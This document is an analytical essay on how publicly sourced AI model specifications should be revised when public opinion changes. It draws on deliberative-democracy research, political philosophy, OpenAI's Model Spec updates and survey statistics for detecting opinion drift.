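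In 2025, Ipsos found that 79% of people across 30 countries agreed that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI, a view that comes close to a principle. *The British reserve* (Ipsos, 2026) reports an average of 80% across 32 countries when the item was repeated a year later. This is encouraging, but it covers only one year, and the principle is so broad that endorsing it requires little of people. It also concerns what companies must tell their customers, so a developer would need to work out what it implies for a model's behaviour.

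The preference for agents that ask permission would be a harder test. In the sixth Global Dialogues round, about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical decisions, even if this made them slower. Participants in the industry-wide forum also wanted final approval over risky actions. But almost none of the Global Dialogues participants had let an AI handle their finances. After a year of approving every payment, some might decide the delay isn't worth it, while others might catch an expensive mistake and be glad of the check.

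Annenberg's data hint at how greater use of AI might affect opinions. In June and July 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, a gap of 25 points. The gap was only 8 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users). In the spring, the gaps had been 12 and 7 points. People's use of AI seems less closely tied to their wish for rules than to their expectations of harm. But these figures compare different people, and those who already liked AI may have used it more. To learn whether use changes what people want from a model, researchers would have to ask the same people about permission or disclosure before they start relying on agents and again afterwards.

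## Whether a view that later fades keeps its authority

Suppose a developer questioned its participants again and found that many had changed their minds. Whether it should change the model depends on why their original answers had authority. The developer might appeal to considered judgment, the idea that people's informed views are the best guide. It might appeal to fair procedure, the idea that the result binds because people reached it properly, as a law still binds after opinion has shifted. Or it might appeal to current consent, the idea that a specification is legitimate as long as people would still endorse it.

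These grounds can lead to different decisions on the same figures. Suppose a weekend of discussion raises support for putting honesty ahead of tact from 45% to 65%, and a year later support is back at 45%. A developer that relies on considered judgment should keep the principle, and one that relies on current consent should drop it. One that relies on fair procedure should keep it until a proper process repeals it. Unless the developer commits to one ground in advance, it can choose whichever one lets it leave the model unchanged.

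### Informed views that do not last

The policy views of the 2019 America in One Room participants mostly went back to where they had been. Fishkin and colleagues argue that such a reversion doesn't undermine a consultation, because its purpose is to learn what a sample of the public thinks while the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards memories fade, and participants return to their usual contacts and media and may hear only one side in the news. On this argument, the later views don't correct the earlier ones, because participants are less informed by then.

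This defence has considerable merit. A patient who chooses an operation after long talks with two surgeons may be unable to explain the choice a month later, but that doesn't make it a bad choice. If she refuses on the morning of the operation, though, the surgeon has to stop, however well informed she was when she agreed. Her earlier judgment is still good evidence of what is best for her, but it doesn't entitle anyone to override her present wishes. The defence therefore works best when a government acts once, soon after the deliberation, for example by setting that year's budget. It works less well for an AI model, which applies its principles every day, perhaps for years, to people who may object throughout.

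The defence also depends on why people returned to their earlier views. Participants in the Danish poll on the euro became more moderate about welfare, but most of that change faded even though they remembered the facts. Some may have given in to friends or to the campaign. Others may have thought further and rejected what had persuaded them at the event, in which case their later answer is the more considered one.

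A more basic reply is that if informed views need continuous support to survive, the people governed by the result never held them. Defenders of panels say a panel shows what everyone would think if everyone had the same chance to learn and discuss. Suppose a government gave everyone that chance, and a year later most people had returned to their old views. Most people would have held the informed views for a few months at most, so a developer that followed those views for three years would be following views the public would keep only if the discussion never stopped.

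Fishkin and colleagues concede that reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes to create a more deliberative society, though they take comfort from the lasting effects on political engagement. A view that needs support isn't necessarily wrong, since judges and doctors also have to look things up. But the objection is about whose view it is. A developer can truthfully say that informed people advised it to put honesty first, but that advice doesn't show that the public wants honesty first.

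### Why anyone else should defer to a panel

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a related objection that would apply even if participants kept their new views after the panel ended. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) describes panels as attractive because they seem to combine a mirror with a filter. Random selection makes the members resemble the public, and discussion filters out uninformed opinions. But the more discussion changes members' views, the less those views resemble the public's. Lafont argues that anyone who then presents the panel's voice as the people's voice is usurping the people's voice.

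Defenders could drop the claim that the panel mirrors the public and rely only on the quality of its judgment. They would then have to explain why its members should be ordinary citizens. Experts might judge better, and so might a panel that excluded people with a strong bias, as courts do when they select juries.

Lafont also does not think outsiders can trust a panel because its members are "like us". If 100 members hear the same evidence and vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, an outsider who shares the values of the 40 has no reason to follow the 60. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) defines blind deference as following decisions without reason to expect them to match the views one would hold on reflection. She does not object when people who know little about a subject follow an organisation whose values they share.

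Lafont probably overstates the point about majorities. Someone who knows nothing about how her values bear on a question has a 60% chance of being in a 60% majority and a 90% chance of being in a 90% majority. Lafont herself accepts that a person isn't following majority rule blindly if she does so because it will most often get her what she wants. Her objection is therefore strongest where a panel is divided and people can tell that the division follows their values. In OpenAI's survey, it would be weak on honesty, where participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and stronger on political or sexual content.

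She has a better argument about reasons. Someone who learns only that a majority approves of editing the genes of human embryos can't tell whether to accept it because the technique is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the risks, so they don't know what else they would have to accept. Users of a model are in the same position when a developer publishes a principle and its level of support without the participants' reasons.

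Lafont would still use panels to start public debates, for example by showing that most people come to accept a minority view once they have heard the evidence. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, doubt that a panel's reasons will get much attention in polarised societies dominated by the media. They suggest that some citizens could treat its recommendations as trustworthy signals instead. If so, people need to know whether the panel's support has lasted. A developer that advertises 65% support from a panel should also disclose that the figure later fell to 45%.

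### What fair procedure requires

A law stays in force even when public opinion turns against it. Unstable opinions would matter much less if public consultations had the same lasting authority. But laws have this authority partly because legislators have a mandate from an election in which most people subject to the law could vote. Opponents can also campaign for repeal, and voters can remove the legislators responsible.

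In company-run consultations, nobody outside the company authorised a thousand participants to settle anything for everyone else. Neither participants who change their minds nor people who were never asked can reopen the question, and the staff who interpret the results answer to their employer. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided which of the public's ideas to use. Both may have chosen well, but the procedure didn't require them to follow the results.

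A company can fairly reply that it needs no mandate to design its own product. Lafont demands justification because laws coerce people, whereas a dissatisfied user can usually switch to another chatbot, though less easily when an employer or a government office has chosen the model. But a developer that gives this reply is describing customer research, and it should not also claim the authority of a democratic decision.

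Asking the public and then ignoring the answer may be worse than not asking. *Mini-publics, Lack of Representativeness and Legitimacy Beliefs* cites two studies of cases where authorities do not carry out a panel's recommendations. Germann, Marien and Muradova found that the gain in perceived legitimacy can vanish, and van Dijk and Lefevere found that it can turn into a loss. Lafont points out that people's perceptions don't settle whether an institution is legitimate, but these results should worry a company that consults the public mainly to win trust.

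Some accountability is possible without elections. Lafont values courts that review laws partly because they give the losing side reasons, which it can use to challenge the decision later. If a developer explained why it had declined a proposal, participants could dispute its reasons, though they would still have no right to a second hearing.

### Whether one generation may bind the next

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, so after about 19 years most of the adults who had accepted a law would be gone. He concluded that every law and constitution should then expire, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of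 right". He doubted that even a power of repeal was enough to justify an old law.

Taken literally, Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws doesn't threaten an AI specification, because the developer will almost certainly have retired the model by then, while most of the participants are still alive. But his answer to the objection that people who can repeal a law are as free as if it had expired still applies. He replied that repeal requires people to organise, and they can't assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions, bribery and private interests get in the way. If a law expires automatically, the people who want to keep it have to organise to renew it. Users of an AI model are worse placed than Jefferson's citizens, because they have no representatives and only the company can repeal a principle.

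In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison admired the idea but thought it unworkable. He warned that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, that each revision would breed factions, and that a society that failed to renew its constitution in time might have no government at all. Property rights would lapse along with the laws behind them, which would discourage steady work as the expiry date approached. He also thought the living owed something for improvements the dead had made.

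Madison's solution was tacit assent. He argued that people consent to an existing law unless they expressly dissent. He added that without some tacit assent, even majority rule would have no basis, because everyone would first have to agree to be bound by majorities.

Madison's worry about a gap in government applies to AI in a slightly different form. A model can't operate without principles while the public decides. If a publicly chosen principle expired, the developer's staff would decide what replaced it, so automatic expiry could reduce the public's influence.

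Tacit assent is much harder to apply to AI. Silence implies assent only if people know the rule and can easily object to it. Many users have probably never read the specification of the model they use, and someone who cancels a subscription may be objecting to the price. Madison admitted that the doctrine could be dangerous in practice and hoped that well-designed government would reduce the danger, but company-run consultations have no comparable safeguard.

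### Consent that follows events

Relying on current consent avoids these difficulties because no authority has to carry over from an earlier view, but it makes a specification depend on when people are asked. Support for police cuts in Austin's budget exercises jumped and fell back within about a year, probably largely because different people took part. A developer that followed current consent through a similar swing would have to rewrite a rule and then change it back.

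Some principles matter most when the public is outraged. Lafont discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of an offender who receives a light sentence and then commits a horrific crime, which politicians use to demand harsher punishment for everyone. Pettit would have a commission of experts and citizens, independent of politicians, oversee sentencing. Lafont replies that only settled public opinion gives lasting protection. She thinks a campaign to bring back the death penalty would have little chance in Europe, where most people firmly reject it, but might succeed in the United States. She offers no data for this, but if she is right, current consent is a safe basis only for principles on which opinion has settled. Nobody has tested which principles for AI meet that condition.

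If a developer counts only the consent that people give in calmer times, someone has to decide when the public is calm enough to be believed, which brings back considered judgment.

AI use may also shape opinions about how AI should behave. If one company's model contradicts users freely and another's almost never does, then after two years the first company's customers may have come to value frankness, while the second's find it rude. Each company could then report that most of its users endorse its own principle, but neither result would show which principle was better. This is only a possibility so far, because heavy users' more favourable view of AI may be a cause of their use rather than a result.

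### The realist objection

Realist political scientists would say that this problem is not new. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels argue that when parties are evenly matched, events the government did not cause, such as an economic upturn, often decide elections. They conclude that voters don't control policy, even indirectly. Achen has said that ideas "flow downward to the people" (Princeton University, *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy*, 2016). Parties and interest groups appeal to people's loyalties and tell them how to think about their problems.

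If this is right, asking people again won't reveal what they really want. The organisers may strongly influence people's answers at the end of a deliberative weekend, and their party may influence their answers just as much a year later. Participants in the 2019 America in One Room event behaved much as a realist would expect, with conservatives moving back to the right and liberals to the left. Relying on current consent would then give the most power over a specification to whoever is best at influencing the public.

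Fishkin and colleagues reply that realists may be describing people's circumstances rather than their abilities. They propose testing this by checking whether people who deliberate reach conclusions that depart from party loyalty. The 2019 participants reached such conclusions over a weekend but largely no longer held them ten months later, while the climate participants' new views seem to have lasted better. People can evidently reason their way to views that differ from their party's, but those views don't always last once people return to ordinary politics.

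Opinions about AI may also be less tied to party than opinions about immigration or taxes. Opposition to local data centres rose by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans in 2026. This could change, since parties can take up any subject once it becomes important enough.

Achen and Bartels want democratic theory to start from social groups and parties instead of individual preferences. A developer who agreed would negotiate with trade unions, churches and disability organisations, and survey fewer individuals. The positions of such organisations may well be more stable, because they keep records of what they asked for and can complain when a company breaks a promise. But many people have no organisation to speak for them, and group leaders would gain even more of the influence that realists describe.

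Fair procedure survives this criticism best of the three grounds. It doesn't require the public to have a fixed will, and letting the losing side try again has value even if both sides took their opinions from someone else. But company-run consultations are weakest on this ground.

### Which of two answers to follow

Keswani and colleagues raise the same problem for a single person. When someone's answers differ, they ask whether an AI should follow the earlier one, the later one, their average or neither. They argue that this depends on the reason for the difference. The later answer is better if the person worked out what mattered to them as they went along, but the earlier one is better if they grew tired and stopped reading carefully. If the person has not yet formed a view, the AI should follow neither answer, and someone should keep asking. In their kidney study, the researchers couldn't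 tell learning from fatigue, so the same data support following either the earlier or the later answer.

Averaging answers makes sense when they differ randomly and are quantities, such as how much weight to give a patient's age. It makes little sense for a yes-or-no rule, because someone who wavers between wanting an honest model and a tactful one doesn't want a model that is honest only some of the time. Keswani and colleagues note that some training methods give recent choices more weight, while others treat conflicting choices as errors. A developer who picks one of these methods is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much a person's earlier views should count.

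When a person gives two conflicting answers, they may not have changed their mind. Suppose that 5% of people change their view over six months, that everyone answers contrary to their own view 10% of the time, and that opinion on the question is evenly divided. About 21% of people will then give conflicting answers, and only about one in five of those will have changed their view. When the answers conflict, the later one will match the person's present view about 59% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

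If the person is asked once more a week later and repeats their most recent answer, the chance that it is their present view rises to about 93%. But they still more likely than not held this view all along, and their first answer was a slip. Repetition can therefore establish what someone thinks now, but it doesn't show whether they changed their mind or whether a change was a good one.

### Tests for a legitimate change of mind

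One test is whether the person has a new reason for changing her mind. Someone who wanted a model to keep every secret users told it may change her mind after learning that it kept secret a user's plan to hurt someone. The test works well when people can point to something they did not know before. But people can easily find reasons for a change that had other causes, and some have good reasons that they can't put into words. A new reason can also be one-sided, like many of the arguments against incinerators that the Dublin jurors heard.

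Another test is whether the person reflected. Reflection is hard to observe, and time spent is a poor measure of it. Participants in the kidney experiments took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, perhaps because they were thinking harder or perhaps because they were just torn. Reflection can also leave people ambivalent, and they may then answer either way. A test that counts only careful changes of mind favours people with the time and education to explain themselves.

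The most promising test is endorsement on review, in which researchers show people both of their answers and ask which one they stand by. This respects people's authority over their own views and catches simple slips. But their choice may change next month. People may defend their latest answer to avoid looking inconsistent, and showing cases side by side can change which answer they prefer. The test also can't detect successful manipulation, because someone whom a model has gradually persuaded will sincerely endorse their new view. Researchers could ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, but those answers might change too.

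Since all of these tests can fail, a developer needs a default for doubtful cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges and asks how far the past should bind either of them. The default in courts is precedent, which judges generally follow even when they disagree with it. But in its 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, the US Supreme Court described this as a norm and not "an inexorable command", and the dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning precedent altogether. A default like this can't remove disagreement, but it obliges anyone who departs from an earlier decision to explain why.

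For a specification, the default would be to keep the earlier informed answer until people had repeated the new one, given reasons for it and stood by it on review. Withdrawn permission should be an exception, for the same reason that a surgeon stops when the patient says no. If people who once let an agent spend their money without asking now want it to ask, the developer should act on the later answer at once, because a mistake would only make the agent less convenient. If people who wanted the agent to ask now say it needn't, the developer has good reason to wait and check with them again.

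## How a publicly sourced AI specification can be revised

A developer can only find out that people have changed their minds by asking them again, so it needs a rule for when to ask. It can set a review date, wait for an event or a measured shift in opinion, give the job to a standing group of citizens, or collect comments continuously.

### Review dates and triggers

A fixed review date protects against neglect and stops the developer from picking a time when the answers are likely to suit it. It also means that people who want a change don't have to organise to get a hearing, as Jefferson complained they must when they seek repeal. Keeping the old principle in force until the review produces a new one avoids the gap that Madison feared.

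The drawback of scheduled reviews is that their timing may have nothing to do with events, and two reviews can miss a swing between them like the one in Gallup's polls. Many reviews will also find no change but cost as much as those that find one. The America in One Room participants of 2019 had lost most of their new views within ten months, so a first review after six to twelve months seems sensible, with longer gaps for principles that pass it. The results should arrive before a training run, since a finding that comes a week late may have to wait for the next model.

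An event such as a serious accident or a new product can also trigger a review. This helps the specification address new situations, but it means asking people when they are most agitated. In Austin's budget exercise, support for police cuts rose from 43% to 93% within days. A developer could survey people immediately to record their views, but change nothing until a second survey some months later, except where people are withdrawing permission.

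Reopening a principle when measured opinion shifts requires regular surveys and produces false alarms, although it sounds more objective. Suppose a developer tracks 40 principles and sets the threshold so that chance alone would reopen each one 1 time in 20. Even if nobody's view changes, the developer will reopen an average of two principles per round. Checking with a fresh sample before acting would remove most of these false alarms. The developer should also compare each result with the original one, not just with the previous round. If support falls by two points a year, no single year's fall will stand out, but the principle will have lost ten points after five years.

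### Standing bodies in Ostbelgien and Ireland

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has had a permanent system of citizen deliberation since 2019. A council of 24 former assembly members, chosen by lot for 18 months, meets once a month, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Shortcut 7 The Ostbelgien Model*. It chooses subjects for assemblies of 25 to 50 residents and monitors what politicians do with the results. *The Ostbelgien Model*, a review of the first five years, counts six assemblies. The eighth began in September 2026 with about 30 people, according to *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet* by the regional broadcaster BRF. After five meetings, it handed over about 13 recommendations on land use (BRF, *13 Empfehlungen*). The council is already collecting residents' ideas for the autumn 2027 assembly (BRF, *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027*).

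The council helps keep consultations from being forgotten. Politicians can reject its recommendations, but parliament has to debate them twice within a year, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). The process is slow, though. Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for direct democracy, reports in *You can never do enough for integration* that the council chose integration as a subject in January 2023, parliament responded that November, and a committee received the draft report on implementation in February 2025. According to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II*, recommendations on teaching emotional skills in schools arrived in November 2024, and parliament adopted its final report on them in March 2026. Monitoring is also incomplete. Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing* notes that politicians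 have not carried out all of an assembly's housing proposals and that no official breakdown exists.

The council follows up on what politicians have done, but not on whether residents still want what an earlier assembly recommended. To check that, it would have to put the subject back on the agenda. A developer that copied the system would need to add this check.

Ireland has no permanent council, so politicians decide whether to consult the public again. Since 2012 its parliament has called a series of assemblies, each with new members and subjects. But one subject came up twice, a constitutional clause about women's duties in the home. A convention recommended changing it in 2013, and an assembly recommended replacing it in 2021. The government then put its own, weaker wording to a referendum in March 2024, and voters rejected it by nearly three to one. They may have objected only to the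 wording, but the result shows that agreement between two panels doesn't guarantee support for a text that officials write afterwards. A developer should therefore show people the final wording of a principle, which OpenAI did not do after its survey on the Model Spec.

### Continuous input and OpenAI's updates

Comments and ratings from users can reveal problems that no survey designer thought to ask about, and they cost little to collect. But commenters are self-selected, and they mostly react to what goes wrong. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, point out that principles a model already follows will seldom come up when people judge its answers. In two existing collections of text that they compared, words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of people's explanations for preferring one chatbot answer to another, but in 11.5% of general statements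 about how AI should behave. Different people wrote the two collections, which may explain part of the gap. Still, if a model is already fair, users may never mention fairness, and a developer that relied on complaints could then drop the fairness rule.

OpenAI usually revises its Model Spec in response to public feedback, problems that staff notice, policy changes, and new capabilities or products, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Staff usually aim to describe how models should behave up to three months ahead.

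OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the first four updates in the table, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces the fifth.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents, a new order of authority, and some changes from the public survey |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
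| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers and false premises; removal of advice meant for older models |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; removal of most style guidance |

The gaps between versions of OpenAI's Model Spec range from about six weeks to eight months. OpenAI published at least four versions during the 16 months that Ostbelgien's parliament spent on the schools recommendations. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduces one of them, from February 2025. Revising the document this often helps keep it suited to the product. Each version is dated and public, so outsiders can see what changed.

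Public input is much less regular. OpenAI credits its survey for some of the changes in September 2025, but its summaries of the later updates mention no new survey. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company asked the public in October 2026 where they disagreed with the new version. Such an open invitation can produce good ideas, but it can't show whether the original participants, or the public as a whole, still hold the views recorded in 2025. The date on the document can also mislead, because OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

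### Drawing principles from people's reasons

Bell and colleagues propose a method called Grounded Constitutional AI for quickly turning large amounts of public input into a constitution. It starts with people's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another and their general statements about AI. A language model rewrites these as short principles, a program groups similar ones, and the model summarises each group. The method keeps the five principles that best predict people's choices between answers, and five more from the groups whose general statements agree most closely.

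An older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, infers people's reasons from their choices alone. In one example, a user typed nonsense words and got two polite replies. The person comparing them chose the longer one because they found the other dismissive, but a program that had only the choice to go on might infer that people want detail.

To compare the methods, Bell and colleagues showed 51 people a ten-principle constitution from each. For their own use, 41 people preferred the new method's constitution and 10 preferred the old method's. The result was almost the same (40 to 10, with one tie) when they chose for the whole United States. But another 50 people, who rated principles one at a time on a five-point scale, agreed with both methods' principles about equally. Their average rating was 4.4 for the new method and 4.6 for the old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also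 rated each principle on seven qualities, and only fairness differed significantly, in favour of the old method.

The two results are compatible. The older method's principles are nearly all about clear, polite and detailed answers, and few people would object to any of them, but someone who reads the whole list can see that it doesn't address falsehood or harm. When a developer surveys the public again, every principle may still be popular even though people want something the document doesn't contain. A repeat survey should therefore ask about the whole document as well as each principle.

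The raters also scored each principle on "constancy", or whether its design should keep it relevant and stable over time. The two lists scored about the same, 4.3 for the new and 4.4 for the old. These scores are guesses about the future, and nobody asked the raters again later. Bell and colleagues describe the resulting constitution as only a candidate, which the people it affects should discuss and ratify. Repeating the procedure every year would be cheap, but a new list might differ only because the language model had changed. Running it several times on the same text would show how much the output varies when public opinion is held constant.

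### A constitution that people amend in rounds

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for writing and revising the specifications of national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee of developers and citizens decides. The committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision counts as contested if a recognisable group still disagrees with it after informed discussion and the disagreement is about values, not facts. The minority's wording then appears beside the main text, with a record of who supported it and why, and the committee reconsiders the provision at scheduled reviews. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open until someone interprets or deploys the model.

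Keeping the minority's wording in the specification makes revision easier, because the next panel has a ready alternative and researchers can check whether support for it has grown. It also makes the document longer and less clear, and developers still have to decide what the model does by default.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee. They report that it works even if half of the citizens are malevolent, provided that 75% of the committee's members act in good faith. The committee reaches 75% because half of its seats go to developers, whom the simulation assumes to be honest, and the other half go to citizens chosen by lot, half of whom are honest. Malevolent members vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time, and honest members do so by mistake 15% of the time. A harmful provision therefore gets about 12 votes from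 malevolent members and six from honest ones, well short of the 25 it needs.

A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions adopted were harmless. When malevolent citizens proposed harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs passed as long as these citizens made up no more than 55% of the population. The limit was 80% when they only flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65% when they mixed the two tactics.

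Much of this protection comes from assuming that the developers are honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were malevolent and developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, nearly everything the committee adopted was harmful. When developers held three quarters of the seats, the committee adopted almost nothing harmful. Giving developers that many seats reassures only people who already trust them, and it leaves citizens with little power.

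The simulation tests resistance to manipulation, not whether people's opinions last. Whether each provision is harmful and whether people truly disagree about it are fixed throughout. Nobody changes their mind, so the scheduled reviews can only correct the committee's mistakes. The most useful finding for revision is that the committee could not keep up with its workload. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, and only 77% of harmless proposals had made it into the document. The committee could handle 20 items a round, and new proposals alone used up that capacity.

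### Whether general principles last longer

Developers have been moving from specific rules towards general values. Anthropic did this when it replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. OpenAI's October 2026 version of its specification is based on faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

General principles will probably last longer, since fewer changes in circumstances can make them obsolete. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering difficult calculation problems, but newer models learn to do this without being told. However, that rule became unnecessary because the technology improved, not because the public changed its mind.

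A principle can be broad and still be removed. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a commentary that compares the last two versions, notes that OpenAI removed "love humanity" and "be curious", each of which had been a whole section. OpenAI left its red-line principles unchanged, including a quite specific promise never to use background instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

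Evidence about public opinion is no stronger. Converse found the least stable answers on his most ideological question. Neither Rehren's comparison of dilemmas with general statements nor one year of steady Ipsos results on disclosure settles whether people's views on general principles are more stable than their views on specific rules. A better test would be to ask the same people, at the same intervals, about a general principle and several rules that follow from it.

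Even if general principles do last longer, the developer may benefit most. Suppose 90% of people support "respect people's autonomy" in both 2027 and 2029, while support for letting a model give adults advice on drug doses falls from 60% to 40%. The developer could allow or refuse the advice in either year and cite the same 90%. OpenAI defends detailed rules on similar grounds, arguing that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would decide.

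Broad principles with stated reasons still offer guidance in situations nobody foresaw, where a narrow rule may not apply or may give an absurd result. A developer could keep this advantage by publishing each principle with a few specific cases that the public has judged, and the date of each judgment. If opinion on the cases changes while support for the principle holds, the developer should change how it applies the principle.

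### What a repeat survey can detect

Whatever prompts a review, the survey has to be large enough to detect a change. When support is near 50% and a developer compares two independent random samples of *n* people each, the change must exceed

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*)

to stand out from sampling error at the usual 5% level. With samples of 1,000, that is about 4.4 percentage points. With two panels of 100 it is about 14 points, and with two assemblies of 30, the size of Ostbelgien's latest, it is about 25. Small panels are useful for working out reasons and wording, but they can't measure drift.

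Suppose 55% of a sample of 1,000 want a model to put honesty ahead of tact, and a year later 51% of a new sample do. The four-point fall could be chance. Now suppose the developer had instead asked the same 1,000 people again, and that 130 had stopped supporting the principle while 90 had started to. The fall is again four points, but the margin now depends on how many people switched:

1.96 × √(share who switched ÷ *n*)

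Here 22% switched, so the margin is about 2.9 points, and the fall is statistically significant. The advantage shrinks as more people switch. If half had switched, as they would if they answered at random, the margin would be 4.4 points again.

Asking the same people again also helps to separate slips from real changes of mind. Suppose the developer had asked them twice in one week at the start, and 18% had contradicted themselves, as expected if each answer had a 10% chance of being a slip. Then about 170 of the 220 switches over the year would be slips, and only about 60 people in 1,000 would have changed their minds, nearly all of them turning against the principle.

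But some people will drop out of the panel, and it won't include anyone who has since reached adulthood or started using AI. If the original participants deliberated, the developer also needs a new group that goes through the same process. If the original participants have moved back toward their earlier views but the new group reaches the original result, the effects of deliberation have probably faded. If both groups now differ from the original result in the same way, the arguments or the circumstances have probably changed, and the developer needs to review the principle.

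For each principle, the developer should report the level of support, the retention share, the change in the control group and the date of the latest survey. The table shows an invented example, with support in percent. The example assumes that the control group did not change during the event itself.

| Principle | Before | End of event | Latest | Control group's change | Retention share | Latest survey |
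|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before spending the user's money | 60 | 78 | 74 | +5 | 0.50 | March 2028 |
| Put honesty ahead of tact | 45 | 65 | 47 | −8 | 0.50 | March 2028 |
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | 86 | 88 | 87 | 0 | change too small | September 2027 |

Half of the event's effect remains for each of the first two principles, but three quarters of participants still support the first, while the second has lost its majority. Without the control group, their retention shares would have been 0.78 and 0.10, and the developer would have concluded that deliberation had a lasting effect on the first and hardly any on the second. The third principle has so much support that its retention share hardly matters.

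These shares also need margins of error. With 1,000 people in each group and 22% of them switching, the margin of error around an estimated share of 0.50 would run from about 0.3 to 0.7. With 100 in each group, it would extend below zero and above one.

The developer should publish the exact question and the number of people who answered it, and keep reporting on principles it has rejected. As Beltoft and colleagues argue, a constitution that records only the winning positions can't show whether the same group keeps losing.
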